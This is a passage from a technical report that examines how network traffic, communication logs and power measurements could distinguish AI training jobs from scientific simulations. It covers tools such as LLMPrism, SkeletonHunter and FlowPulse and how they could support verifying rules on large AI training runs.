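| Broadcast from rank 6 | 512 | 2,519,496 |
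| Reduce to rank 3 | 16 | 2,518,488 |
| Neighbor exchange, 8 × 8 with wraparound | 8,192 | 421,336 |
| Neighbor exchange, 16 × 4 | 1,024 | 200,152 |

The order of subtraction affects the result. If AChax subtracts a neighbor exchange on an 8 × 2 × 4 grid before the one on the 8 × 8 grid, it finds only 7,168 bytes per pair for the 8 × 8 exchange, because the two grids share some pairs.

The team also applied AChax to a real run of LAMMPS on 96 ranks. The tool described the communication as

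The traffic is the sum of 13,354 times a broadcast from rank 0, 700 times a reduce to rank 0, and 19,318,888 times a neighbor exchange on a 4 × 4 × 6 grid with wraparound.

The numbers are bytes per pair of ranks. Each rank has six neighbors, so the neighbor exchange accounts for 11.1 gigabytes, and the other two terms add up to 1.3 megabytes. AChax found the correct grid without any information about the program. Some neighbor traffic was left over because it subtracts the same amount for every pair, and LAMMPS sent more data along one axis than the others.

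LAMMPS performed some all-reduces, but the formula contains none. The profiler, mpiP, works at the level of calls and recorded each all-reduce as a reduce to rank 0 followed by a broadcast from rank 0.

*Improved Accuracy for Automated Communication Pattern Characterization Using Communication Graphs*, a 2017 follow-up, replaces the matrix with a graph that includes information about collectives. It also lets the tool subtract less than the maximum, so that one pattern does not use up bytes that belong to another. The tool still explained little of the traffic of Xolotl, which simulates how plasma affects surfaces. Roth eventually found that a library used by Xolotl built its own collectives from point-to-point messages.

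Roth lists two unsolved problems that would also affect AI training: programs that renumber their ranks and programs whose ranks communicate in smaller groups. For example, AChax could describe the earlier eight-rank job with tensor, data and pipeline parallelism as a neighbor exchange on a 2 × 2 × 2 grid. Because the pipeline messages are the smallest, they would limit how much AChax could subtract, and nearly all the tensor and gradient traffic would remain unexplained. The analyst could at least tell from the large remainder that the description is incomplete.

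### Message sizes instead of call names

MPI call names identify a program well partly because they reflect its programmers' habits. For the same reason, they are less useful for recognizing the same kind of computation in different software.

In *Exploring and Quantifying How Communication Behaviors in Proxies Relate to Real Applications*, Aaziz, Cook and colleagues had to classify proxy applications, small programs that imitate larger ones. They first grouped programs by the MPI functions they used, which worked poorly because a proxy can do the same job with different functions. They then described each program by 13 numbers: the number of messages in each of ten size ranges, the total number of messages, and two average data rates. They recorded each program on 128 ranks and grouped the results by similarity.

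Three of the four proxies were closest to the program they imitate: ExaMiniMD to LAMMPS, SW4lite to the earthquake code SW4, and SWFFT to the cosmology code HACC. The fourth, Nekbone, did not match Nek5000. The comparison used no information about partners or call names, so a network observer could attempt something similar. However, packet counters and flow records do not preserve the original message sizes.

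The result is weaker than it appears. The distances in the published chart reach 1.5 million, which suggests that the researchers did not rescale the 13 numbers. If so, the largest numbers would have dominated the distances, and two programs could be close mainly because they sent similar amounts of data.

The study also shows that strict statistical tests can mislead. SW4 sent exactly 3,347 messages between each pair of communicating ranks, and SW4lite sent 3,345. Because these counts never varied, two almost identical patterns tested as overwhelmingly different. Aaziz and colleagues concluded that such tests were unsuitable for this comparison.

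### Logs from AI training

None of these datasets contained neural network training, so the error rates on them do not measure how well a classifier would separate training from simulation. The methods would also need different logs, because IPM and mpiP record MPI calls, and a training job that uses NCCL might make few or none. A nearly empty MPI log from a busy GPU job could suggest training, but a simulation that communicates through NCCL would also produce one.

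An analyst could apply the call-distribution method to NCCL logs. *NIXT* (2026), which describes a tool for analyzing NCCL Inspector's output, lists collective type and message size among the recorded fields. But the mix of calls depends on how the user divides the model, as Borzyk's runs with and without sequence parallelism showed. A classifier trained on only one of these settings could easily label the other as a different program. Gaps in the recording, like those Laso and colleagues found, would distort the mix further.

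The type of collective also does not distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) describes tests on six neural networks of a modified version of NCCL that logs the bytes sent between each pair of GPUs. When DeepSeek V3, a large language model, ran inference on 16 GPUs, the log contained all-reduces and all-gathers, which also occur in training.

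No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have classified a mix of AI and simulation jobs from MPI or NCCL logs, though some of the necessary data already exists. *Congestion Management in High-Performance Interconnection Networks Using Adaptive Routing Notifications* (2025) uses MPI traces of a scientific computing benchmark and of 512 processes training Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, but only to simulate congestion. For simulations, Nansamba and colleagues extended a profiler so that programmers can mark which MPI calls form a halo exchange, which could provide labeled examples for a classifier.

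Other recent work identifies programs without communication data. *SIREN* (2025), which describes a system for recognizing software on supercomputers, warns that methods based on a program's behavior can fail on very noisy data or unfamiliar variants. One alternative is to compare the program files, using a technique from malware detection that recognizes similar files as well as identical ones. This would be less useful for AI jobs, because the file that runs is often the Python interpreter, which can run training, inference or a simulation. Whalen and colleagues had the same difficulty with multipurpose software such as Matlab, whose communication varied too much for their methods.

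The closest test on mixed jobs used GPU sensor readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They split the data so that no run appeared in both the training set and the test set.

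## Recognizing training jobs from network flows

Jiang and colleagues designed LLMPrism to diagnose customers' slow training jobs from flow records. The system first has to identify which GPUs belong to the same job and which form of parallelism connects each pair.

### How LLMPrism labels a pair of GPUs

In the earlier 128-GPU example, rank 0 is in a gradient ring with ranks 8, 16 and 24, and it exchanges pipeline messages with rank 32.

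After sorting the GPUs into jobs, LLMPrism divides the flows between each pair of GPUs into training steps. It uses change-point detection, a statistical method for finding where the behavior of a series shifts, such as where closely spaced flows give way to a long pause.

The system then compares the sizes of each pair's flows within a step. It labels the pair as pipeline traffic if the flows are all the same size, and as data-parallel otherwise. Ranks 0 and 32 exchange 32 messages per step, 16 in each direction, each 16.8 megabytes, so they count as a pipeline pair. Ranks 0 and 8 exchange pieces of gradient buckets. Buckets usually differ in size because each holds the gradients of whole weight arrays, so this pair counts as data-parallel.

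The last stage corrects labels by treating data-parallel pairs as links in a network. If LLMPrism has mislabeled the pair 8–16 as pipeline traffic, the other three links of the ring still connect all four ranks. LLMPrism therefore places ranks 8 and 16 in the same data-parallel group and relabels the pair as data-parallel.

This correction works only if most errors are of that kind. If LLMPrism labeled the pipeline pair 0–32 as data-parallel, that error would join two separate gradient rings. The pairs 8–40, 16–48 and 24–56 would then lie inside the combined group, so the correction would turn one wrong label into four. The correction would also fail if a job's gradient flows all had the same size, because every pair in the ring would start with the wrong label.

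### Results on a training platform

From one minute of flow records, LLMPrism found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs. In a test on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, 96 percent of the pair labels were correct before the correction stage and 100 percent after it. The system also reconstructed when each training step ran, with an error of at most 0.3 percent, or 6 milliseconds for a two-second step.

The platform ran language model training, so LLMPrism only had to separate one training job from another and one form of parallelism from another. These results therefore do not measure how well it separates training from simulation. LLMPrism labels traffic only as pipeline or data-parallel. It would mislabel even some training traffic by counting the uneven all-to-alls of a mixture-of-experts model as data-parallel.

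A minute of records can also be too short to identify a job's members. In the earlier DiLoCo example, four learners synchronize every 100 steps, or every 200 seconds. Over fast links, about 70 percent of one-minute windows would contain no synchronization, and in those windows LLMPrism would count four jobs instead of one.

### The same rules applied to simulations

The table shows what LLMPrism's rules would produce for simulations described earlier. These results come from applying the rules by hand, not from an experiment. They assume that each flow record covers one message and that LLMPrism correctly finds the simulation's time steps or iterations.

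| Simulation | Flow sizes per pair and step | Labels | Apparent training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo exchange, equal blocks, 64 ranks | One | All pipeline | A pipeline without gradient synchronization |
| The same with 8-byte all-reduces | Two for half of the neighbor pairs, otherwise one | Mixed | Eight data-parallel groups of eight ranks |
| Halo exchange with varying message sizes, 64 ranks | Several | All data-parallel | Plain data parallelism on 64 GPUs |
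| Fourier transform of one field, 1,024 ranks | One | All pipeline | A pipeline with 62 partners per rank |
| Fourier transforms of different numbers of fields, 1,024 ranks | Several | All data-parallel | Plain data parallelism on 1,024 GPUs |
| LU factorization, 256 ranks | One along rows, several along columns | Mixed | Sixteen-way data parallelism with 16 pipeline stages |

The first case is the 4 × 4 × 4 grid of ranks with 512-cell blocks. Every message between neighbors is 10.5 megabytes, so LLMPrism would classify all 192 neighboring pairs as pipeline traffic and find no data-parallel part.

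Adding an 8-byte all-reduce changes the result. With recursive doubling, each rank exchanges messages with six partners, three of which are also halo neighbors. The pairs that are also halo neighbors now have two flow sizes, so LLMPrism would classify them as data-parallel. These pairs link the ranks into eight 2 × 2 × 2 cubes, which LLMPrism would treat as data-parallel groups. Ignoring very small flows would avoid this error.

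Halo exchange messages can also vary in size within a step. A solver like AMG2023 sends smaller messages on coarser grids, and adaptive refinement changes how many boundary values two ranks share. Sometimes the difference is slight. If LULESH had blocks with 512 cells per side, each face would have 512² cells but 513² nodes. A message with one value per cell would be 0.4 percent smaller than a message with one value per node, so the label would depend on how much variation the software tolerates.

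As few as 63 links can connect 64 ranks, so if 63 suitably placed pairs had varying message sizes, LLMPrism's correction stage would also relabel the other 129 neighboring pairs as data-parallel. The simulation would then look like one large data-parallel group.

In the 32 × 32 arrangement for the Fourier transform, two ranks can share a row or a column but not both, so each pair uses only one message size, even if row and column messages differ. But if the program transposes three velocity components together and later a single pressure field, each pair exchanges messages of two sizes, in a ratio of 3 to 1. LLMPrism would then label all these pairs as data-parallel and join all 1,024 ranks into one group.

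LU factorization produces the traffic that looks most like a training job's. In the 16 × 16 example, a program can broadcast each panel by passing it from one column of ranks to the next. Each pair along a row then has one large message per iteration, which LLMPrism would label as pipeline traffic. Along the columns, the ranks swap matrix rows and exchange small messages to find the largest entries. Those pairs have several flow sizes, so LLMPrism would label the columns as 16 data-parallel groups, connected like pipeline stages. The timing is also similar, because a panel moves from column to column as a micro-batch moves from stage to stage.

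This result depends on how LLMPrism divides the record into steps. Each rank's part of the panel shrinks by 8.4 megabytes every 16 iterations, or about every three seconds at the start. If LLMPrism treated a whole minute as one step, the row pairs would also have many sizes, and it would put all 256 ranks in a single data-parallel group.

### Additional tests

A classifier for mixed workloads could use LLMPrism's labels as a starting point and then check whether the resulting job makes sense.

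Counting a GPU's communication partners can rule out ordinary pipeline parallelism, in which a GPU exchanges activations with at most two others, one in the previous stage and one in the next. The halo exchange has six partners per rank and the Fourier transform has 62, so neither can be an ordinary pipeline. This check would not rule out a simulation cut into slabs, because an inner slab has exactly two neighbors.

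Slabs usually exchange data all at once, while pipeline stages send one after another, so start times can tell them apart. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, the delay of about 0.27 seconds per stage is long enough to show up in flow records.

Unlike the messages of a training pipeline, the panels in LU factorization travel only one way around each row and get smaller over time. An analyst could look for both differences in a few seconds of recorded traffic.

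For groups labeled data-parallel, the analyst can count the pairs of ranks that exchange data. A single ring through 32 ranks uses 32 pairs, while an all-to-all uses all 496. If nearly every pair exchanges data, the traffic suggests a Fourier transform or expert parallelism rather than a gradient ring.

Other common descriptions of training traffic are less useful for distinguishing it from simulation traffic. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) lists equal data volumes and a common start among the traits of training collectives, but a simulation with equal blocks and wraparound boundaries has both.

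The classifier would also need to be able to answer "neither", an option that LLMPrism lacks.

### Inferring parallelism from network-card readings

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers parallelism without flow records, using the throughput of each network card averaged over one second. Alibaba Cloud developed the system to find network faults in a service where customers train models in containers, which are isolated software environments.

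The system sends test messages between network cards to find faults. Testing every pair in a job with 2,048 cards took 2,034 seconds per round, so the system tries to test only the pairs that the job uses. In a 512-GPU example with eight-way tensor, data and pipeline parallelism, each GPU exchanges data over the network with only nine others.

SkeletonHunter converts each network card's throughput into a frequency spectrum that shows how quickly its bursts repeat and how this changes over time. It then clusters cards with similar spectra. Cards in the same cluster probably serve GPUs that hold the same part of different copies of the model. The system orders the pipeline stages by comparing when their bursts begin. Testing only the inferred connections cut the testing time for 2,048 cards to 25 seconds.

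During six months in production, the system found network failures with 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall. Those figures do not measure the accuracy of the inferred parallelism.

The clustering method has built-in assumptions about training. It favors clusters of equal size, requires the average cluster size, rounded to a whole number, to divide the number of cards evenly, and never puts two cards from the same server in one cluster. Suppose the halo exchange with 64 ranks runs on eight servers with eight GPUs each. All the cards would have similar spectra, but the rules would force them into eight clusters of eight. With no delay between the clusters, the job would look like eight-way data parallelism with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server, a common layout for training.

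Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred connections may be wrong for jobs that do not follow the usual training pattern, such as those that debug communication software. They suggest checking whether the connections still match the actual bursts.

An analyst with flow records could make a stricter check. In the inferred training layout, network traffic goes only between GPUs in the same position on different servers. If the simulation's ranks are numbered in order, each rank sends three of its six messages to other servers, and one of those three goes to a GPU in a different position. A third of the network traffic would not fit the inferred layout.

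### Repetition at a switch port

Another way to recognize training might be to test whether a job's traffic repeats exactly. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to detect links that silently drop packets.

FlowPulse is for networks with packet spraying, in which a leaf switch spreads the packets of each flow over all available spine switches. In the earlier example with eight hosts under each leaf, a ring all-reduce delivers 31.5 gigabytes from the spine to each leaf in every training step. With 16 spine switches, each port from the spine receives about 1.97 gigabytes. If the path through one spine switch is out of service, the other 15 ports receive 2.1 gigabytes each. In general, a flow of d bytes puts

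d / (s − f)

bytes on each remaining path, where s is the number of spine switches and f is the number that the flow cannot use.

The load can differ between ports, but each port's load should stay nearly the same from one step to the next. Krebs and colleagues call this temporal symmetry. FlowPulse predicts the load from a formula or a simulation, or learns it from the first few steps. It reports a fault when the measured load differs from the prediction by more than 1 percent. If a link drops 1.5 percent of its packets, a port with a predicted load of 1.97 gigabytes falls short by nearly 30 megabytes, which exceeds the 1 percent threshold of about 20 megabytes.

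In simulations of a network with 32 leaf and 16 spine switches, the system made no errors with the 1 percent threshold when the faulty link dropped at least 1.5 percent of packets. It could not detect a drop rate of 0.8 percent in that network, but it could in a smaller one with fewer paths.

FlowPulse does not have to recognize the training job, because the communication library tags the packets of one all-reduce with the step number. The switches give those packets priority so that other traffic does not affect how they spread. An outside analyst would have to find the repeating period without these tags.

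### Do simulations repeat too?

Many fixed-grid simulations would probably pass the same test, as long as the number of exchanges per step and the routes do not change. In the 64-host halo exchange, each leaf would receive 252 megabytes from the spine per time step, or 15.7 megabytes per port.

The halo exchange would repeat less precisely over a single step, but only because it sends less data. If switches choose paths at random, the typical variation in a port's packet count is about the square root of the count. The table applies this to packets that hold 4,096 bytes of data:

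| Traffic measured | Packets per port | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| One training step | 481,000 | 0.14% |
| One simulation step | 3,840 | 1.6% |
| 100 simulation steps | 384,000 | 0.16% |

An analyst who added up the traffic from 100 simulation steps would find almost the same regularity as in one training step. Switches that send packets to the shortest queue spread them more evenly, which would reduce the variation in both cases.

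Other simulations would fail the test. If an iterative solver needs 100 iterations in one time step and 103 in the next, its traffic rises by 3 percent, well above FlowPulse's threshold. Adaptive grids, moving particles and LU factorization also change the load on a port over time.

But some training jobs would also fail a test for repetitive traffic. Krebs and colleagues note that FlowPulse does not yet support all-to-alls whose traffic changes between steps, as in expert parallelism. A rule that classified repetitive traffic as training could therefore flag a fixed-grid weather model and miss a mixture-of-experts language model.

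On a shared network, other jobs can change the load on a port even when the job of interest repeats perfectly. For this reason, *Mitigating Network Noise on Dragonfly Networks through Application-Aware Routing* (2019), a study of the Aries network, relies only on counters in the network cards. An analyst could also use such counters to test for repetition, as long as each card serves one job at a time.

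### From repetition to even spreading

*SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a successor to FlowPulse, no longer depends on repetition. The destination switch counts how many packets of a single flow arrive from each spine switch. If a flow of N packets can use k paths, each path should carry about N/k packets, and a clear shortfall on one path indicates a fault.

The communication library reports each flow's size in advance, and the source switch prioritizes one flow at a time. In networks with 64 spine switches, the system could detect a link that drops 1.5 percent of packets within one training step of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Detecting a link that drops 0.5 percent took up to five steps. These step counts are extrapolations from a smaller test network.

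SpraySense works with any sprayed flow of known length, and it can combine small flows to collect enough packets. Detecting a 1.5 percent drop rate takes about 7,000 packets per path. A 10.5-megabyte halo message spread over 64 paths provides 40 packets per path, so the system would need 175 such messages between the same two leaf switches. The method could therefore monitor a simulation as well as a training job, but an observer can't tell which of the two is running from how evenly the packets spread.

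### Tests with both kinds of job

No study appears to have tested whether flow records can distinguish AI training jobs from scientific simulation jobs in a mix of the two. The closest tests use measurements from inside the server.

*NVBleed* (2025) describes an attack in which a spy program monitors activity on one NVLink connection to identify another user's program. The test included eight molecular dynamics benchmarks and ten neural networks, which were trained with data parallelism on a set of handwritten digits. The researchers recorded 50 traces of each program, then used 80 percent of the traces to train a classifier and 20 percent to test it. The classifier therefore had to recognize programs that were already in its training data, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar program trains a neural network.

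Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does address that broader question, and 65 of their 1,404 runs were scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations. But it relies on GPU readings such as power, temperature and memory use. A comparable test for flow records would need simulations whose network traffic resembles that of training, including LU factorization and slab-shaped halo exchanges, as well as training jobs with pipeline and expert parallelism.

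## Using network signatures to check rules on AI training

A rule on AI training might cap the computation in a single run, require developers to report large runs, or reserve a publicly funded machine for science. To enforce such a rule, a checker has to identify the jobs it covers. Network traffic records can help, but how far the checker can trust them depends on who controls the equipment that produces them.

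### Who controls the measurements

| | Center checking its users | Cloud provider checking customers | Inspector checking an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and port counters | Center | Provider | Operator, unless the inspector installs equipment |
| Software that runs the job | Mostly the user | Customer | Operator |
| Job schedule and usage records | Center | Provider | Operator |
| Checker's access to code | The center can usually ask for it | Normally none | Temporary, if the agreement allows it |

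A computing center is in the best position to check compliance with rules on AI training because it runs the switches and the scheduler and has the application in which the user described the project.

A cloud provider also controls its network, even when customers install all the software on the servers they rent. It normally doesn't look at their code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore bases its proposal mainly on data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance, such as GPU-hours, power use and bandwidth between servers. The paper warns that a provider may have a reason to report falsely if it and the AI developer belong to the same firm or have close financial ties.

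An inspector checking an operator, for example under an international agreement, can't rely on readings the operator supplies, because the operator owns the switches, writes the software and keeps the schedule. At a shared supercomputer, the center could be checking its users while an outside inspector checks the center.

In every case, whoever controls a job's software can also alter its traffic, usually at some cost in speed.

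### Classification by cloud providers

Heim and colleagues outline a process in which a provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that are large enough to train the most advanced models. The provider measures known jobs on that hardware and uses the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer asks for such a configuration, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It compares the answer with the classifier's result and investigates further if the result is uncertain.

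Heim and colleagues note that scientific jobs also run on AI chips, but they expect providers to be able to tell these jobs from AI jobs. They suggest numerical precision as one clue, because AI jobs tend to use fewer bits per number than simulations do. That information comes from counters inside the GPU, which a provider can't easily read if the customer controls all the software on the server.

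Most jobs are too small for the provider to need to check. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, such a run would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. SAKURAONE, with 800 GPUs, would need almost ten years. A rule with this threshold would rarely apply to most shared supercomputers. A rule against training commercial chatbots on public computing time would need a far lower threshold.

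The classifier would also need regular updates, because changes in training methods and hardware change the signatures.

### Twenty training runs among 10,000 jobs

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a center runs 10,000 jobs in a year, and 20 of them are large training runs covered by a rule. A classifier detects 99 percent of the training runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other jobs. It flags

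0.99 × 20 = 19.8 training runs and 0.01 × 9,980 = 99.8 other jobs,

so only about one flag in six is correct. These error rates are assumptions, and probably optimistic ones. Heim and colleagues consider even a 5 percent error rate potentially too high if false alarms go to a regulator. In this example, it would mean 499 false alarms.

A size threshold removes most of the jobs that could cause a false alarm. Suppose only 400 jobs are large enough for the rule to apply, including all 20 training runs. The classifier then raises 3.8 false alarms instead of 99.8. The center should add up usage by project before applying the threshold, because a long training run is often split into many jobs, each continuing from the last saved state.

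The center could also take a second measurement of every flagged job. In the table, this measurement is assumed to detect 95 percent of training runs and wrongly confirm 5 percent of other jobs. The table also shows the results if it confirms 30 percent of the jobs that the classifier wrongly flagged.

| Procedure | Training runs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
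| Traffic classifier | 19.8 | 99.8 | 17% |
| Size threshold, then classifier | 19.8 | 3.8 | 84% |
| Classifier, then second measurement with independent errors | 18.8 | 5.0 | 79% |
| Classifier, then second measurement that shares some errors | 18.8 | 29.9 | 39% |
| Size threshold, classifier and independent second measurement | 18.8 | 0.2 | 99% |

A second measurement is therefore much less useful if the same simulations fool both.

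Whether 100 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on how easily they can be checked. A center would have about two a week and could settle many of them by asking the user or looking at the code. An inspector who had to negotiate access to the code each time could not work this way.

False alarms would also come in clusters. If a classifier misclassifies one materials code as training, it may do so every time that code runs. A code that accounts for a tenth of the center's jobs could cause 1,000 false alarms. But once the center has examined the code, it can record its traffic and recognize later runs.

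### Recording the signatures of approved jobs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a formal version of this for inspectors. The operator gives the inspectors temporary access to the code of a permitted job. The inspectors confirm that the job is what the operator says it is, and record its power draw, network activity and other external measurements while it runs. After that, they only compare new measurements with the recording, and ask to see the code again if the two differ too much.

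This method has an advantage over an ordinary classifier because its reference data come from the operator's own machines and software. The training data for a classifier built elsewhere might include neither. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible within two years, but they don't know how stable the signatures would be or how finely inspectors would have to distinguish types of job. They had AI inference in mind, where a few popular models account for much of the work.

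A center's regular simulation codes would suit the method in some ways. When a weather model runs every day on the same grid and the same number of GPUs, its ranks exchange messages of the same sizes with the same partners. Inspectors could record the number of partners per rank, the bytes exchanged per time step and the size of the all-reduces. These values would stay the same if the job ran on different servers, but the share of traffic leaving each leaf switch could change completely.

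Research jobs vary more. In the earlier simulation with 2,048 cells per side, each rank sends 62.9 megabytes per step on 64 ranks but 15.7 megabytes on 512. A single recording would not cover both runs, so the inspectors would need a formula for how the traffic changes with the number of ranks, checked against a few test runs. Codes with adaptive grids or a varying number of solver iterations would need a wider tolerance, which would make it easier for a different job to fit within it. A new version of the code might require a new recording.

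The number of programs to check seems manageable. On Mira, the 110 programs that remained after Chunduri and colleagues' filtering accounted for 91 percent of all core-hours. Inspectors could examine a similar list and leave the remaining core-hours unexplained, as long as there are too few of them to break the rule. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of argument compute accounting.

On a machine with 10,000 H100s, 9 percent of a year's GPU time comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the 10²⁶ threshold but enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 27 trillion tokens. Inspectors enforcing a ban on all large language model training would have to examine many more of the small programs.

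### Network taps and repeated simulations

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside security features in the chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The taps would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts would check whether it fits the jobs the operator has declared. Unlike a port counter, a tap captures the content of messages, so an analyst could check whether a supposed halo exchange contains pressures and velocities.

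Both sides would need to trust the taps. The operator has to be sure the taps don't leak secrets or sabotage the machine, and the inspector has to be sure the operator hasn't tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on a simple, open design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and limit what the taps can send out. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the analysts also need the keys.

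Where to tap the network is also a problem. Tapping every connection between GPUs would mean redesigning hardware that is proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps on the cables between servers would be easier to install but would miss NVLink traffic, which made up about 98 percent of the bytes in the 128-GPU training example. These taps would still capture that job's gradient all-reduce.

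Baker and colleagues also describe a check for simulations that doesn't depend on network traffic. Many simulations regularly save their full state. An inspector can pick two consecutive saved states at random, restart the program from the earlier one on a trusted computer, and see whether it reaches the later one. If 10 percent of the intervals in a declared simulation were false, 30 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

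A repeated run may not match the original to the last digit, because ranks can add numbers in a different order each time, and a turbulent flow amplifies small differences. Repeating only a short interval reduces this problem. The inspector could also compare the traffic signatures of the two runs. However, the repeated run can't rule out other work on the machine during the original job, so the inspector would still need compute accounting.

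*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap on the links between a data center and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing them. The inspector keeps the hashes and can later demand the original data for a check in a secure facility. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

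This tap monitors traffic entering and leaving the machine, so it would not record an all-reduce or a halo exchange inside it. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps within the cluster to future work. Their design also requires the operator to store the original data for as long as the agreement demands, which could be a heavy burden for a center whose users transfer large simulation files.

### Limiting bandwidth instead

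Inspectors would not need to interpret traffic if the network made large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of GPUs, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and switches in person and with cameras, without seeing any code.

They rate limits on bandwidth between servers as highly feasible within a year, although they estimate one to two years for a version with dedicated networking equipment. They give traffic patterns inside servers only a medium rating, because GPUs in a server exchange a lot of data during both training and inference.

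Their example uses groups of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. In data-parallel training, each group would have to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, a group mainly needs to receive text, which takes about 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, so a bandwidth limit could leave plenty of room for inference and still block the gradients.

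The main objection is that training with infrequent synchronization needs much less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart allow for this by assuming that groups synchronize 100 times less often and compress their gradients by a factor of 100. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second, which would still slow such a run by a factor of about 100.

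Participants in Covenant-72B cut their average traffic by a factor of more than 4,000, so the assumed factor of 10,000 is plausible. Even so, each participant's compressed contribution of about 2 gigabytes would take more than four hours to send at the proposed limit. Better compression or less frequent synchronization would shorten the delay, so regulators might have to lower the limit over time. They could not lower it much below 85 kilobytes per second without slowing inference, unless the operator also compressed the text.

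Pipeline parallelism does not easily get around the limit either. Scher and Thiergart also calculate that a model that represents each token by 5,000 numbers could process only 12.5 tokens per second across such a link. Llama 3.1 405B processed about 2.6 million tokens per second in training.

The limit would hinder permitted work. Loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a group would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest restoring full bandwidth occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Those periods would need separate monitoring. Services that generate images or video might be impossible.

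Slow connections between groups of GPUs would be a much bigger problem for a shared supercomputer, because large simulations need fast connections too. Suppose each GPU in a group of 128 holds a block with 512 cells per side, and the blocks form a 4 × 4 × 8 arrangement. In every time step, the group sends 16 face messages, totaling 168 megabytes, across one of its smallest sides to the next group. At 125 kilobytes per second, sending them takes 22 minutes.

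No other limit would solve the problem. A simple simulation might finish a time step in 3 milliseconds, which would require the two groups to exchange more than 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, over a third of what Llama training needs without compression. Any limit high enough to allow this simulation would also allow training with compressed gradients or infrequent synchronization.

A center could still apply the limit to part of its machine. Simulations on up to 128 GPUs would run there at full speed, as would Monte Carlo programs that rarely communicate. A training run confined to one group would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The center would need signatures or repeated runs only for the larger simulations on the rest of the machine.

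### Power and current as second evidence

An advantage of electrical measurements is that inspectors can attach their own sensor to a supply cable, without needing readings from the operator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used such a sensor to test the idea of approved-job signatures. The sensor, a current probe, recorded one NVIDIA H200 GPU while it was idle or running inference. A statistical model learned the patterns of these permitted activities without any examples of training.

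The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a single GPU and a small language model, and the permitted jobs included no scientific simulations. A center's list of approved codes would be much more varied, which would probably make the check less strict.

Kimpson also found that the result depends on complete reference recordings. When none of the recordings included idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the GPU was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When the recordings that trained the model lacked idle time but those that set the alarm threshold included it, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors can catch this kind of failure by occasionally running a known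 training job and checking that the monitor detects it, a precaution that would also make sense for traffic signatures.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training with a power meter for a whole facility. About once a second, large training runs alternate between computation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. Their method follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings per second.

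These simulations compared training with inference. Kimpson and colleagues caution that the meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other jobs with a similar cycle also set it off. A scientific simulation that computes for most of a second and then exchanges data could be one of them, and its network traffic would have the same rhythm. At a shared supercomputer, a power meter might therefore repeat some of the traffic classifier's mistakes. For those jobs, a better second check would be evidence that doesn't depend on timing, such as the numerical precision of the calculations or the result of rerunning part of the simulation.
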